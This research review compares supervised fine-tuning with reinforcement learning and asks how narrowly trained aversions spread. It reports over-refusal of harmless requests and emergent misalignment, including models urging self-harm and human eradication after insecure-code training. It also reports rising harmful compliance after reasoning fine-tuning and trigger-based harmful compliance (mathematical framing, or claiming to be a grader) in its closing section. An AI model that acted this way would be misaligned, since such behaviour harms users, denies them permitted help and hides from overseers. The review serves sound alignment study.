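Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, mainly studied SFT on its own. They trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions written by a larger model, then tested them on code, science and following instructions. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had improved a great deal at mathematics but had improved little or got worse elsewhere, as earlier studies had found. Over eight passes, several of the non-mathematics scores fell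 at first and then rose above their starting level, so researchers who stopped after one pass would have concluded that SFT does not generalise.

The number of updates is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. Three of their runs made 640 updates each:

| Examples | Passes | Examples per update | Score on graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 59.9% |
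| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 46.8% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 63.3% |

The first two runs processed the same number of examples, and the one with repetition did better by 13 points. The third run processed eight times as many examples as each of the first two.

Who wrote the answers also mattered. The original model scored 44.1% on the science questions and 37.5% on coding. Training on the larger model's long solutions raised these scores to 63.3% and 55.1%. When Ren and colleagues kept the same problems but used human solutions of mixed quality, the scores were only 38.4% and 20.4%. An RL model would look far better compared with the second SFT model than with the first. The size of the trained model mattered too. On the long solutions, a 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse on every benchmark.

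Training on the long mathematics solutions made models more willing to answer harmful requests, although no example dealt with such requests. Reasoning that excused the request, for instance as educational, appeared in 6.3% of the original model's responses, 31.0% after training on the solutions with the exploratory reasoning removed, and 67.3% after training on the full solutions. Refusal is a kind of aversion, and here it weakened because of how the solutions were written. A difference in style between the SFT recipes and the RL model's own recipes could similarly affect a comparison of the two methods.

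Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same model and problems, with the same number of updates, batch size and maximum answer length. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and the other results were mixed. They did not match total compute, and they drew no general conclusion about which method is better.

### Counting the answers

Hou and colleagues focused on how many answers each method learns from. They ran GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with about 17,400 mathematics problems and eight rollouts per problem. The model's average score on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics rose from 33.8 to 43.8. An SFT dataset usually has one correct answer per problem, so it contains about an eighth as many answers as the GRPO run used.

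The SFT datasets were built using four matching criteria, and only the last two allow more than one answer per problem. Each dataset came in two versions, one with answers from a larger Qwen model and one with answers from the model just trained with RL.

| What matches RL | Contents of the SFT dataset | Size | Score outside mathematics, larger model's answers | Score outside mathematics, RL model's answers |
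|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One correct answer per problem, from up to 128 attempts | 15,607 or 14,512 | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Solvable prompts | One correct answer for each problem that the model solved at least once during RL | 9,963 or 10,020 | above the first row | above the first row |
| Correct rollouts | As many correct answers to each problem as RL had produced | 39,623 | – | slightly below RL |
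| Total rollouts | The same correct answers plus 98,641 wrong ones | 138,264 | 36.7 | 43.7 |

When the total number of rollouts was matched, SFT on the RL model's answers equalled RL. A mixture of 90% RL-model answers and 10% larger-model answers scored 44.4, which was 0.6 higher than RL, and Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL. The evidence for this is weak, because each score comes from one training run and has a standard error of a little over 0.4, which makes the difference about as large as its standard error. With a second Qwen model, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

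Another problem is that the best SFT data came from an RL-trained model. The result shows that SFT can pass on what RL has produced, but a developer may still have needed RL, because SFT on the larger model's answers stayed at 36.7 with the same number of rollouts.

The last criterion needs changing before it can be used for an aversion. Hou and colleagues trained on the wrong answers with full weight, arguing that most of them contain good reasoning. Two Qwen models judged the intermediate steps to be at least mostly correct in 91% and 82% of a sample. When about 10,000 wrong answers were replaced with new correct ones, the score was 43.4, so the wrong answers had done no visible harm. But for an aversion to eggplant, a wrong rollout is a recipe that uses eggplant, and SFT on it would teach the model to use eggplant. The tester can give SFT the same number of eggplant-free recipes as appeared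 in the RL rollouts, or generate more until the SFT dataset is as large as the full set of rollouts. Neither option fully matches what the RL arm received, since RL also learns from the eggplant recipes by making them less likely.

Matching compute did not make up for having fewer answers. When Hou and colleagues trained for three passes on the 39,623 correct answers, which took nearly as much compute as one pass through the full dataset, the model did worse outside mathematics. It also did worse with four, two or one answers per problem and correspondingly more passes. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found that repetition beats a single pass over more examples. The results may differ because the full dataset of Hou and colleagues has eight answers to every problem, so one pass repeats each problem eight times, whereas the single-pass run of Ren and colleagues used each problem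 only once.

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit to variety. They had a Qwen model label the mathematical methods used in the answers and counted only methods that appeared at least 100 times. With one answer per problem, the RL model's answers covered 101 methods, and with eight they covered 132. The same may be true of recipes. If the SFT dataset has one eggplant-free stew for each request and most of them use zucchini, the model may learn to prefer zucchini. Eight stews per request would probably include other substitutes.

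The average of twelve benchmarks may also be misleading, because about four fifths of the gain from RL comes from three of them. On one of these, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL model scored 45.7%, and the SFT model trained on one answer per problem from a larger model scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so a score of 1.1% probably means that the scoring program could not find answers in the expected format, and part of the gap may be due to formatting. A test of aversions, such as whether a model leaves aubergine out of recipes, has the same weakness, because a model that replies with a question instead of a recipe also mentions no aubergine.

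### Rewards that carry no information

RL can change a model even when the rewards are random. *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues (2025) made this well known when it reported large gains on a mathematics benchmark after training Qwen mathematics models with random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews the dispute that followed. One proposed explanation is that the models had seen the benchmark before and RL reinforced the memorised answers. Another is that the clipping in the RL formula favours answers that are already likely. Other researchers found no consistent improvement.

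In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave every rollout a random score between 0 and 1 and trained on either a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts or a broad set of 10,000. The table shows how training on the narrow set affected OLMo 3, an open model that had already been through SFT.

| Benchmark | Before | After about 400 steps of random rewards |
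|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 86% | about 32% |
| General knowledge | about 65% | 62% |
| Following instructions | about 79% | 77% |

The damage was almost entirely limited to the subject of the prompts. With the broad set, which mixed mathematics, code and instruction following, all three scores fell sharply. A Qwen mathematics model, by contrast, improved with the narrow set. With a broad set of chat prompts, it improved very little on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another.

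Clay and colleagues attribute the narrow result to the model sampling its most likely answers most often, so that those answers are rewarded by chance most often. This cannot fully explain the result, because in a method that compares rollouts with their group's average, the same answers are penalised by chance just as often, and the expected update is zero. The remaining explanations are chance effects that accumulated over hundreds of updates, or a bias from another part of the algorithm, such as clipping. The narrow prompt set is also smaller, so each of its prompts came up far more often, and the experiment does not separate the effect of repetition from that of subject.

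When an RL run trains an aversion to eggplant on recipe requests alone, some of its effect on aubergine might come from doing RL on recipes. To measure that part, the tester can add a run with the same prompts and uninformative rewards. Shuffling the real scores among the eight recipes in each group is better than drawing new ones, because it keeps the updates at a realistic size. The equivalent for SFT is a run on recipes from the same source without the eggplant filter.

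### What to hold equal

1. Prompts. Both arms should get the same requests with the same variety of wording. Even then, they may not learn from the same ones. GRPO in effect skips any request on which all the rollouts score the same, such as one for a fruit salad, while SFT still learns from it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that read images, attributes part of RL's advantage to this kind of filtering, which favours prompts of medium difficulty. The tester can record which prompts gave RL a signal and run a second SFT arm on those alone.

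2. Answers seen. The report of a comparison should give the number of different answers, the number of passes and the author of the answers. The simplest way to match authorship is to sample recipes from the starting model and fine-tune on the ones without eggplant. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) is a controlled comparison of it with GRPO. One difference remains, because the RL arm keeps drawing new answers as the model changes. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) isolated that difference while teaching models to give shorter answers. SFT on continually refreshed samples shortened the answers and preserved accuracy. With a fixed dataset, the same objective shortened them only modestly and accuracy dropped substantially.

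3. Compute. No single budget is fair to both methods, since RL has to generate its answers as well as train on them. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) compared SFT with an RL method that learns partly from another model's answers, and did so twice. With the same number of outside answers, the RL method peaked at 89.5% and SFT at 83.2%. With the same number of training steps, SFT was ahead early on and the RL method overtook it later. An early stop would have reversed the second result.

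4. Starting model. If the RL arm needs some SFT before it can earn any reward, the SFT arm should start from the same checkpoint. How much help RL needs depends on what the model already does. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for writing a particular film quotation. One that wrote it in 3.5% of attempts before training reached 99.9%, one that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never wrote it at the start never learned to. An aversion to eggplant should be easy to start, because any model sometimes writes a recipe without it. A preference for a rare ingredient may not be.

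5. Success on the trained triggers. The two models should avoid eggplant equally often when the tester compares their use of aubergine. Relative spread does not remove the need for this, because the ratio can change during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models start by using each vegetable in 80% of recipes. The SFT model ends at 5% for eggplant and 35% for aubergine, a relative spread of 45/75, or 0.60. The RL model ends at 30% and 60%, which gives 20/50, or 0.40. SFT seems to spread the aversion further. But if an earlier SFT checkpoint also stood at 30% and 60%, the two methods had the same spread at the same strength of aversion, and the SFT run had merely gone on for longer. Saving checkpoints throughout both runs makes it possible to check.

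## Training by example: how far an aversion or preference spreads

SFT on a narrow set of examples also changes how a model treats other inputs. Researchers have measured this on requests that differ from a training example by a few words, gambles with far larger prizes than any in training, and questions with no obvious connection to the examples. The size of the effect varies widely between models, and the cause does not seem to be the same in every case.

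### Refusals and the harmless words around them

Many developers train refusal by fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. When the model also turns down harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a stuck process, researchers call this over-refusal.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. One example asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors endorse a product as genuine users. Only the fakery is harmful, but SFT raises the probability of a refusal after the whole request. The model can therefore come to associate refusing with harmless phrases such as "create a video", "endorse my product" and even "Can you help me", which the paper calls refusal triggers. It may then refuse a look-alike, which is a harmless request built from these phrases,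 such as one for help with a birthday video.

To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep everything else. They accepted a clean version only if GPT-4o would answer it. One training request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Its clean version asked how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote each clean version three times. The closest rewrite changed the phrasing but kept every object and action, the next could drop one object or action, and the loosest could drop any number. The loosest rewrite of the filing cabinet request asked how to safely obtain documents from an office environment.

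The table shows the share of these harmless requests that an "uncensored" Llama 3 model refused. The model seldom refused anything at the start.

| Request | Before | After SFT on refusals alone | After SFT on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, wording kept | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new phrasing | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
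| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model trained on refusals alone refused nearly everything, so we can learlittle about triggers from its results. In the last column, harmless requests with helpful answers carried 80% of the weight in the loss, and refusals fell as the requests differed more from the training text. The rise in refusals for the loosest rewrites was 0.64 times that for the clean versions. The ratio was the same for a Llama 2 model trained with a variant of SFT in which each refusal follows a few words of apparent compliance.

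Each rewrite changes both the meaning and the wording, so either could explain the decline in refusals. The closest rewrites barely affected refusals, which suggests that exact phrasing mattered little, but they kept most of the distinctive nouns. Xue and colleagues did not test requests that keep the nouns but change the activity, such as a request to design a filing cabinet for an office. They found that the ordinary requests a Llama 2 model refused were closer to the refusal triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered, but those representations encode wording as well as meaning.

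As a remedy, developers usually add harmless examples from a general collection. Xue and colleagues instead used only 248 harmless examples made from the refusal triggers, and compared this with adding roughly 22,000 examples from a general dataset called Alpaca. With the trigger-based examples, the training data includes both refused and answered requests about creating videos, with only the harmful ones refused. The next table shows refusal rates on separate test sets for the Llama model and an uncensored Qwen model.

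| Test requests | Llama: before | Llama: general examples | Llama: matched examples | Qwen: before | Qwen: general examples | Qwen: matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14% | 99% | 92% | 9% | 100% | 95% |
| Harmless, modelled on harmful ones | 10% | 96% | 56% | 6% | 90% | 75% |
| Harmless, chosen to provoke refusals | 17% | 100% | 59% | 10% | 100% | 52% |
| Everyday conversation | 5% | 57% | 21% | 3% | 43% | 15% |
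| Database questions | 1% | 99% | 5% | 0% | 74% | 1% |
| School mathematics | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

With matched examples, the models refused far fewer harmless requests and still refused most harmful ones. Refusals remained above the original level on nearly every set in Xue and colleagues' figures, although they write that the remedy brings refusals below that level. The problem was worst for harmless requests modelled on harmful ones, 75% of which the Qwen model still refused.

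Xue and colleagues suggest that database questions provoke refusals because words such as "inject" and "drop" sound dangerous. The mathematics row does not fit this explanation well, because the Llama model refused 96% of school arithmetic problems, few of which contain such words. The model may have learned to refuse by default and to answer only questions that resembled the general examples. That would be closer to a change in behaviour on all inputs than to an aversion that spreads from its triggers.

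The harmless examples also had to be close to the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues built them from the looser rewrites, the Llama model's refusals in everyday conversation rose from 21% to 55% when the rewrites dropped one element, and to 60% when they dropped several. The model also complied with fewer harmful requests, about 4% instead of 8%. This suggests that recipes with zucchini would limit the spread of a trained aversion to eggplant better than general conversation would.

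Misplaced refusals also occur in commercial models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search for behaviours that models show in the wrong context. When the search targeted misplaced refusals, 100% of the outputs it returned for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted as such, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these figures do not measure how often users encounter them. The training of such models also goes well beyond SFT.

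### Risk aversion at larger stakes

Varying the size of a prize lets researchers test whether a learned preference spreads to inputs much further from the training examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models to be cautious in gambles with prizes up to $100, then tested them on prizes many orders of magnitude larger. Their interest is in safety, because an AI system with bad goals might accept a modest, likely payment for cooperating if it disliked risk enough, but developers can only afford to train that dislike on small sums.

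The training target is a particular degree of caution, given by the utility function

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

where $x$ is the change in the model's wealth in dollars. The model should choose the option with the highest average utility. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an average utility of −0.684, the same as a certain payment of about $38. The model should therefore take $40 over the coin flip, although the flip pays $50 on average. It should still take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5, so refusing every gamble would be wrong.

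The latest version of the paper, dated 2 July 2026, reports how often Qwen3-8B chose the safe option at astronomical stakes:

| Training on low-stakes gambles | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| SFT | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

Tie training is SFT in which some questions have two or more equally good options. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its parameters. An abstract on the ICML conference website, apparently an earlier one for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, gives 65% for SFT, 67% for tie training and 46% for DPO.

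The risky option had the higher average payout, so the 2% baseline does not mean that the original model liked gambling. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B was close to risk-neutral, meaning that it was guided by average payout, at every scale from $10 to $10 million. The four frontier models in that study became more cautious as the stakes rose, so they would probably have a different baseline on the same test.

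Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues describe the effect as partial generalisation across 98 orders of magnitude. This is less remarkable than it sounds because the utility function flattens quickly. Going from nothing to $100 raises utility by 0.63, while going from $1,000 to any larger sum raises it by less than 0.0001. Above a few hundred dollars, nearly all prizes count as equal, and the choice depends on the chances of winning or losing. The SFT training answers also show the utility calculation before the chosen option, so a model that has learned to copy the calculation can apply it to a prize of any size. This resembles rule transfer more than the spread of a general dislike of risk.

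Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, repeated the three training methods on four newer models. Their table of results for astronomical stakes looks much less orderly:

| Model | Before | SFT | Tie training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.0% | 63.3% | 57.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 38.5% |
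| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% | 33.5% | 86.5% | 3.5% |

SFT raised the rate in all four models, by 6 to 59 percentage points. Each figure comes from one training run and at most 200 gambles, and the first SFT figure excludes many answers that the scoring program could not read. DPO also trained on fewer questions than SFT, so the columns are not a fair comparison of the methods.

The SFT models seem to have learned more than blanket caution. One test set includes a safe-looking option that only an excessively cautious agent would take. After SFT, both Gemma models chose correctly about 96% of the time, up from about 80%. In some models, the aversion also spread to other goods. Gemma-4-12B chose the target option more often when the stakes were computing time (from 19% to 74%), lives saved (16% to 52%) or a user's money (23% to 73%). The change for users' money may be unwelcome, since a developer might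 want the model to be cautious with its own resources but still follow users' wishes about theirs.

All of those tests used the same format as the training data, a list of options with numerical probabilities. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format in several ways. Each cell below shows the rate of the target choice before and after SFT.

| New format | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
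|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice inside a longer piece of work | 69% → 66% | 26% → 57% | 51% → 90% | 70% → 66% |
| Choice made by calling a software tool | 73% → 63% | 57% → 59% | 33% → 99% | 36% → 64% |
| Probabilities given in words | 70% → 91% | 19% → 67% | 86% → 100% | 97% → 92% |
| Budget to divide, no list of options | 9% → 0% | 11% → 0% | 19% → 52% | 8% → 30% |

The aversion spread to every format in Gemma-4-12B, but Qwen3.5-9B, which had the highest SFT score at astronomical stakes, improved in only one of the four. The clearest evidence for the two Qwen models is in the bottom row, where their typical answer after SFT was nine tokens long and put the whole budget into the gamble. Once they stopped calculating, they showed no caution. A model that had become generally averse to risk should have kept some money back.

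The models' answers to questions about their own attitudes support the same conclusion. SFT raised Gemma-4-12B's agreement with risk-averse statements from 51% to 67%, but its agreement with risk-neutral statements rose more, from 53% to 74%. The other three models changed less. When Dhoot and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B towards a written description of a cautious character, its agreement with risk-averse statements rose above 93%.

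SFT on choices can sometimes change how a model describes itself. *Interim Research Report* describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on 288 multiple-choice questions, each with a risky and a safe option. When the model was then asked to rate its attitude to risk from 1 to 10, its answer was consistent with the choices it had learned, although no training example involved such a rating. The two studies differ in models and data, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. One possible cause is that a worked calculation already accounts for each safe answer, which makes SFT less likely to change anything else about the model.

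### Old bird names and Israeli dishes

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) found that a learned behaviour can also spread to inputs with no visible connection to the training examples, unlike the test inputs in the experiments so far. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asks for the name of a bird species and the answer is a name that went out of use after the 19th century. Afterwards, the model often behaved as if it were living in that century. For example, it described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states.

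When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to use old German names for cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, it behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. The change followed the content of the examples, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning on any set of short, odd answers might make a model erratic. Betley and colleagues also reproduced some of the experiments on open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

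In an experiment very close to the recipe case, researchers trained a model to name only Israeli foods when a user asked for a dish. The model then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Features are patterns in the model's internal activity that researchers can associate with a topic. Those related to Israel in general became more active, but those for Israeli food did not. A test of progressively less similar foods, from Israeli dishes to Lebanese dishes to desserts, would have missed the political answers, which were the largest side effect.

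Their explanation compares three things that the model could have learned from the bird data, written $D$:

$$P(D\mid \text{19th century}) \approx P(D\mid \text{19th century for birds only}) \gg P(D\mid \text{modern assistant})$$

A modern assistant would hardly ever give 208 obsolete bird names in a row, so training moves the model away from that character. The data fit both a 19th-century speaker and someone who belongs to the 19th century only when naming birds, because both would give the same names. Betley and colleagues think pretraining determines which of the two the model learns. Pretraining text contains a great many 19th-century speakers and nobody of the second kind, so the broad version should require smaller changes to the parameters. In related work on bad medical advice, Turner and other researchers found that, for the same training performance, confining the bad behaviour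 to medicine took larger parameter changes than letting it spread.

The explanation came after the results, and Betley and colleagues say they cannot use it to predict what effect a new dataset will have. Chance also affects the outcome. In another experiment, they trained the model to act as a particular US president when the prompt included a code containing that president's number, and left some presidents out of training. Some runs never learned to handle the missing presidents. In others, accuracy on them jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in the training loss, so the loss alone could not show which runs had succeeded.

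### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The best-known case of distant spread came before the bird-name experiment. In 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning on wrong advice in many subjects, by fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences and by RL.

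A result like this needs a control model trained on good code. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, including the insecure code, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the content of the answers caused the spread rather than the prompts.

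The amount of spread depended heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues express each increase as a share of the largest possible increase, where 0 means no change and 1 means every answer is bad. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, Gemma-4-31B 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. Model size did not explain this order. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, which may account for part of its score. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

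The original dataset of insecure code had a weak effect on these models. After training on it, the eight models' average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment have used. The broader test showed an effect, including an increase of 0.18 in discriminatory answers, so a model can pass the usual test even when training has changed its behaviour.

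Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B resisted because of its architecture. They trained small add-on matrices instead of the full model, and in most layers those matrices could not reach the part that mixes information between tokens. That cannot be the full explanation, because Dhoot and colleagues attached their add-ons to the same parts of the same model and, with different data and settings, used DPO to raise its rate of safe choices at astronomical stakes from 6% to 39%.

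Fine-tuning on good answers can also cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected chemistry questions from an online forum and fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, whereas Domingues and colleagues found almost none in their controls. The results may differ because human-written text is further from what a trained assistant would write, so fine-tuning on it could weaken some of the assistant's earlier safety training. If so, part of what looks like the spread of an aversion or preference is the loss of behaviour the model had learned earlier.

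Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a way to teach a model the narrow behaviour without the broad one. In most cases, misalignment grew as the model fitted the training data more closely. They varied how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice, but no schedule produced a model that fitted the data equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. An SFT model may therefore spread its aversion further simply because it has learned it more thoroughly, which strengthens the case for comparing models that perform equally well on the triggers.

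The effect of training also depends on the model it starts from. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes insecure-code training on versions of one model saved at different points during pretraining. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction reversed repeatedly from earlier to later versions. With two base models of unknown history, it would be hard to predict the direction of the effect.

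### Wording, meaning or character

Refusals spread partly through shared wording. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests built from the words of harmful ones, and they do so less often as fewer of those words remain. Meaning probably contributes too, since changing only the phrasing made little difference, but the experiments change wording and meaning together, so they cannot separate the two effects. Neither wording nor meaning seems to explain the refusals of arithmetic.

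In the benchmark, the risk aversion taught by SFT mostly spread as a procedure. Models applied the calculation to prizes of any size, but the two Qwen models lost their risk aversion when a new format stopped them from calculating. Gemma-4-12B is the best evidence for a broader aversion, because it stayed cautious with a new format, a new good and a budget with no options to choose from. Even so, its descriptions of its own attitude did not become consistently cautious.

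The bird names are the clearest case of an inferred character. A question about the number of US states is far in meaning from a question about birds and shares hardly any words with it. The two answers share only the kind of speaker who would give them. The same account fits the Israeli dishes, though a general association with Israel would have much the same effect.

It is less clear whether emergent misalignment spreads through an inferred character or through similarity between inputs. In favour of an inferred character, Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on wrong advice made them recommend harmful things directly. General damage would not obviously produce such different kinds of bad behaviour. But similarity also has some influence, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found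 that the more a test prompt's internal representation overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two. Both explanations could apply to one model, with the character determining what kind of behaviour appears and the overlap determining how strongly a given question elicits it.

A test of learned aversions should cover what the kind of person who has the aversion would also avoid, as well as things similar in meaning. Suppose a developer trains a model by example to leave shrimp and crab out of its recipes. If the aversion spreads by meaning, the model will also leave out lobster, then perhaps fish. But a cook who never uses shellfish may well be keeping kosher, and a model that has inferred that its examples come from such a cook might also drop pork, which a test limited to seafood would miss.

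## Training by reward: how far an aversion or preference spreads

Experiments with RL do not settle whether a behaviour trained by reward spreads less than one taught through example answers. In some experiments, the behaviour stayed close to the situation that earned the reward. In others, it affected games, conversations and workplace scenarios outside the training. One might expect reward to spread a behaviour less because a reward is only a number, given to text the model wrote itself, while example answers carry information beyond the behaviour a developer wants to teach. The old bird names, for instance, also suggested a 19th-century speaker, and the model picked up both.

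### A maze of office emoji

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, used RL to train several language models to move through an emoji maze, choosing one of four directions at each turn. Reaching a triangular ruler, an almost meaningless goal, earned a reward. Reaching a card index brought a penalty, and a receipt was neutral.

They then averaged the model's internal activity over the choices that led to each kind of tile. If $a_R$, $a_P$ and $a_N$ are the averages for the rewarded, punished and neutral tiles, the vector for reward is

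$$v_R = a_R - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_P + a_N)$$

and the vector for punishment is the same with $a_R$ and $a_P$ exchanged. The two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. The formula produces some of this by itself, because three averages that are equally far from one another would give a cosine of −0.5, where −1 means exactly opposite. But the vectors were also nearly opposite when the calculation subtracted only the neutral average from each, and for the same three averages that version would give +0.5.

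Adding the punishment vector to a model's activity during tasks unrelated to the maze made it describe itself more negatively, go back on its own reasoning to a pathological degree, refuse more and express more uncertainty. The reward vector had the opposite effects. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, activity along the reward vector was higher when the model's answer was correct, even among answers given with equal confidence. Han and colleagues conclude that RL uses a general representation of how well things are going for the model relative to its goals, which they call a functional welfare axis. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

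*desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* describes the maze as only "(mostly)" semantically neutral. Perhaps models learn slightly more positive associations with rulers than with card indexes from ordinary text. To control for this, Han and colleagues swapped the emoji that earned rewards and penalties, and the effects remained. The effects also held across model families, model sizes and RL algorithms. They largely persisted when SFT replaced RL, so the axis does not distinguish the two methods. The vectors also worked in models that had never trained on the maze, which suggests that training used an existing direction rather than creating one.

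These results do not show that the trained models like rulers, because the researchers added the vector by hand in the steering tests. Those tests reveal what kind of internal signal the maze training engaged, but not how the training changed the model's behaviour towards rulers outside the maze. Andy Han, the first author, designed some of the sentiment questions to examine this, but found the answers unclear. Based on an informal check, Han thinks the model does not like the rewarded emoji outside the maze.

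A general signal can therefore help a model learn something narrow. A model that loses reward for every eggplant recipe might represent each one as a bad outcome, along the same internal direction that responds to a wrong sum. That shared direction doesn't tell us whether the model will also avoid recipes that use the word "aubergine".

### Shape before colour

One could test spread in the maze by replacing the triangular ruler with a straight one, or with another object that shares only part of its appearance. Brown and Young (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, but on much simpler agents, using small image-processing networks rather than language models.

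Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, in a series of random mazes. Reaching it earned 1 point, and every other step cost 0.1. Brown and Young then placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. They gave every object a score $s$ and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

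Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the other pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to compare in training.

These preferences spread to objects that shared a feature with the training object. After training on a red cross, an agent tended to pursue other crosses and other red things, and shape mattered more than colour overall. The reward cannot explain that difference, because the training object always had both features. Brown and Young connect it to a known bias towards shape in this type of network. By analogy, the features a language model already represents most strongly would determine whether an aversion to eggplant spreads to purple vegetables, Mediterranean vegetables or words that begin with "egg".

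The agents' training history mattered too. Ninety-six agents trained on a second object after the first, and the first object's features kept their value. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value and the second object's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. This is probably because the shared feature already leads the agent to the second object, so the reward has little to correct. By analogy, a model that already avoids shrimp and then loses reward for shrimp tempura may learn hardly anything about tempura. Reversing the order of the two objects could change the final preferences considerably. Language models also have a training history before any experiment on aversions begins.

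### A behaviour tied to a framing

Language models can also learn from reward to show a behaviour only when a request takes a certain form. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used RL to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to comply with harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. In 60 training steps, the share of 313 new harmful requests that received a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% with the mathematical framing. The share rose somewhat when the same requests were phrased as programming tasks, and barely rose when they were part of a narrative scene, began with "Hypothetically", or were in plain wording.

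The behaviour therefore spread widely to new subjects, since none of the test requests had been part of the training. It spread only a little across framings, and that spread seemed to depend on how similar the framings were, as a programming task resembles a mathematics problem more than a story does.

The reward partly caused this narrowness, because training penalised the behaviour when the same kind of request was worded plainly. Adding "hypothetically" changes the plain request by only one word, so the penalty probably carried over. The programming and narrative framings are a better measure of spread, because training neither rewarded nor penalised the behaviour there. However, every version of the experiment discouraged the behaviour on plain requests, so none shows how far it would have spread otherwise.

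Khursheed and colleagues also ran control experiments that never rewarded harmful answers, using models that had first learned to follow a written set of rules and almost never gave harmful answers at the start. Under the mathematical framing, these models ended up giving harmful answers about 8% of the time, which was gpt-oss-20b's starting rate. RL on similar requests alone was therefore not enough to produce the large rise.

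In a further experiment, the trigger was an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. The untrained model gave no harmful answers with or without this paragraph. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the paragraph and under 1% of those without it. Midway through training, the model also gave harmful answers to up to a third of requests without the paragraph, before this share fell.

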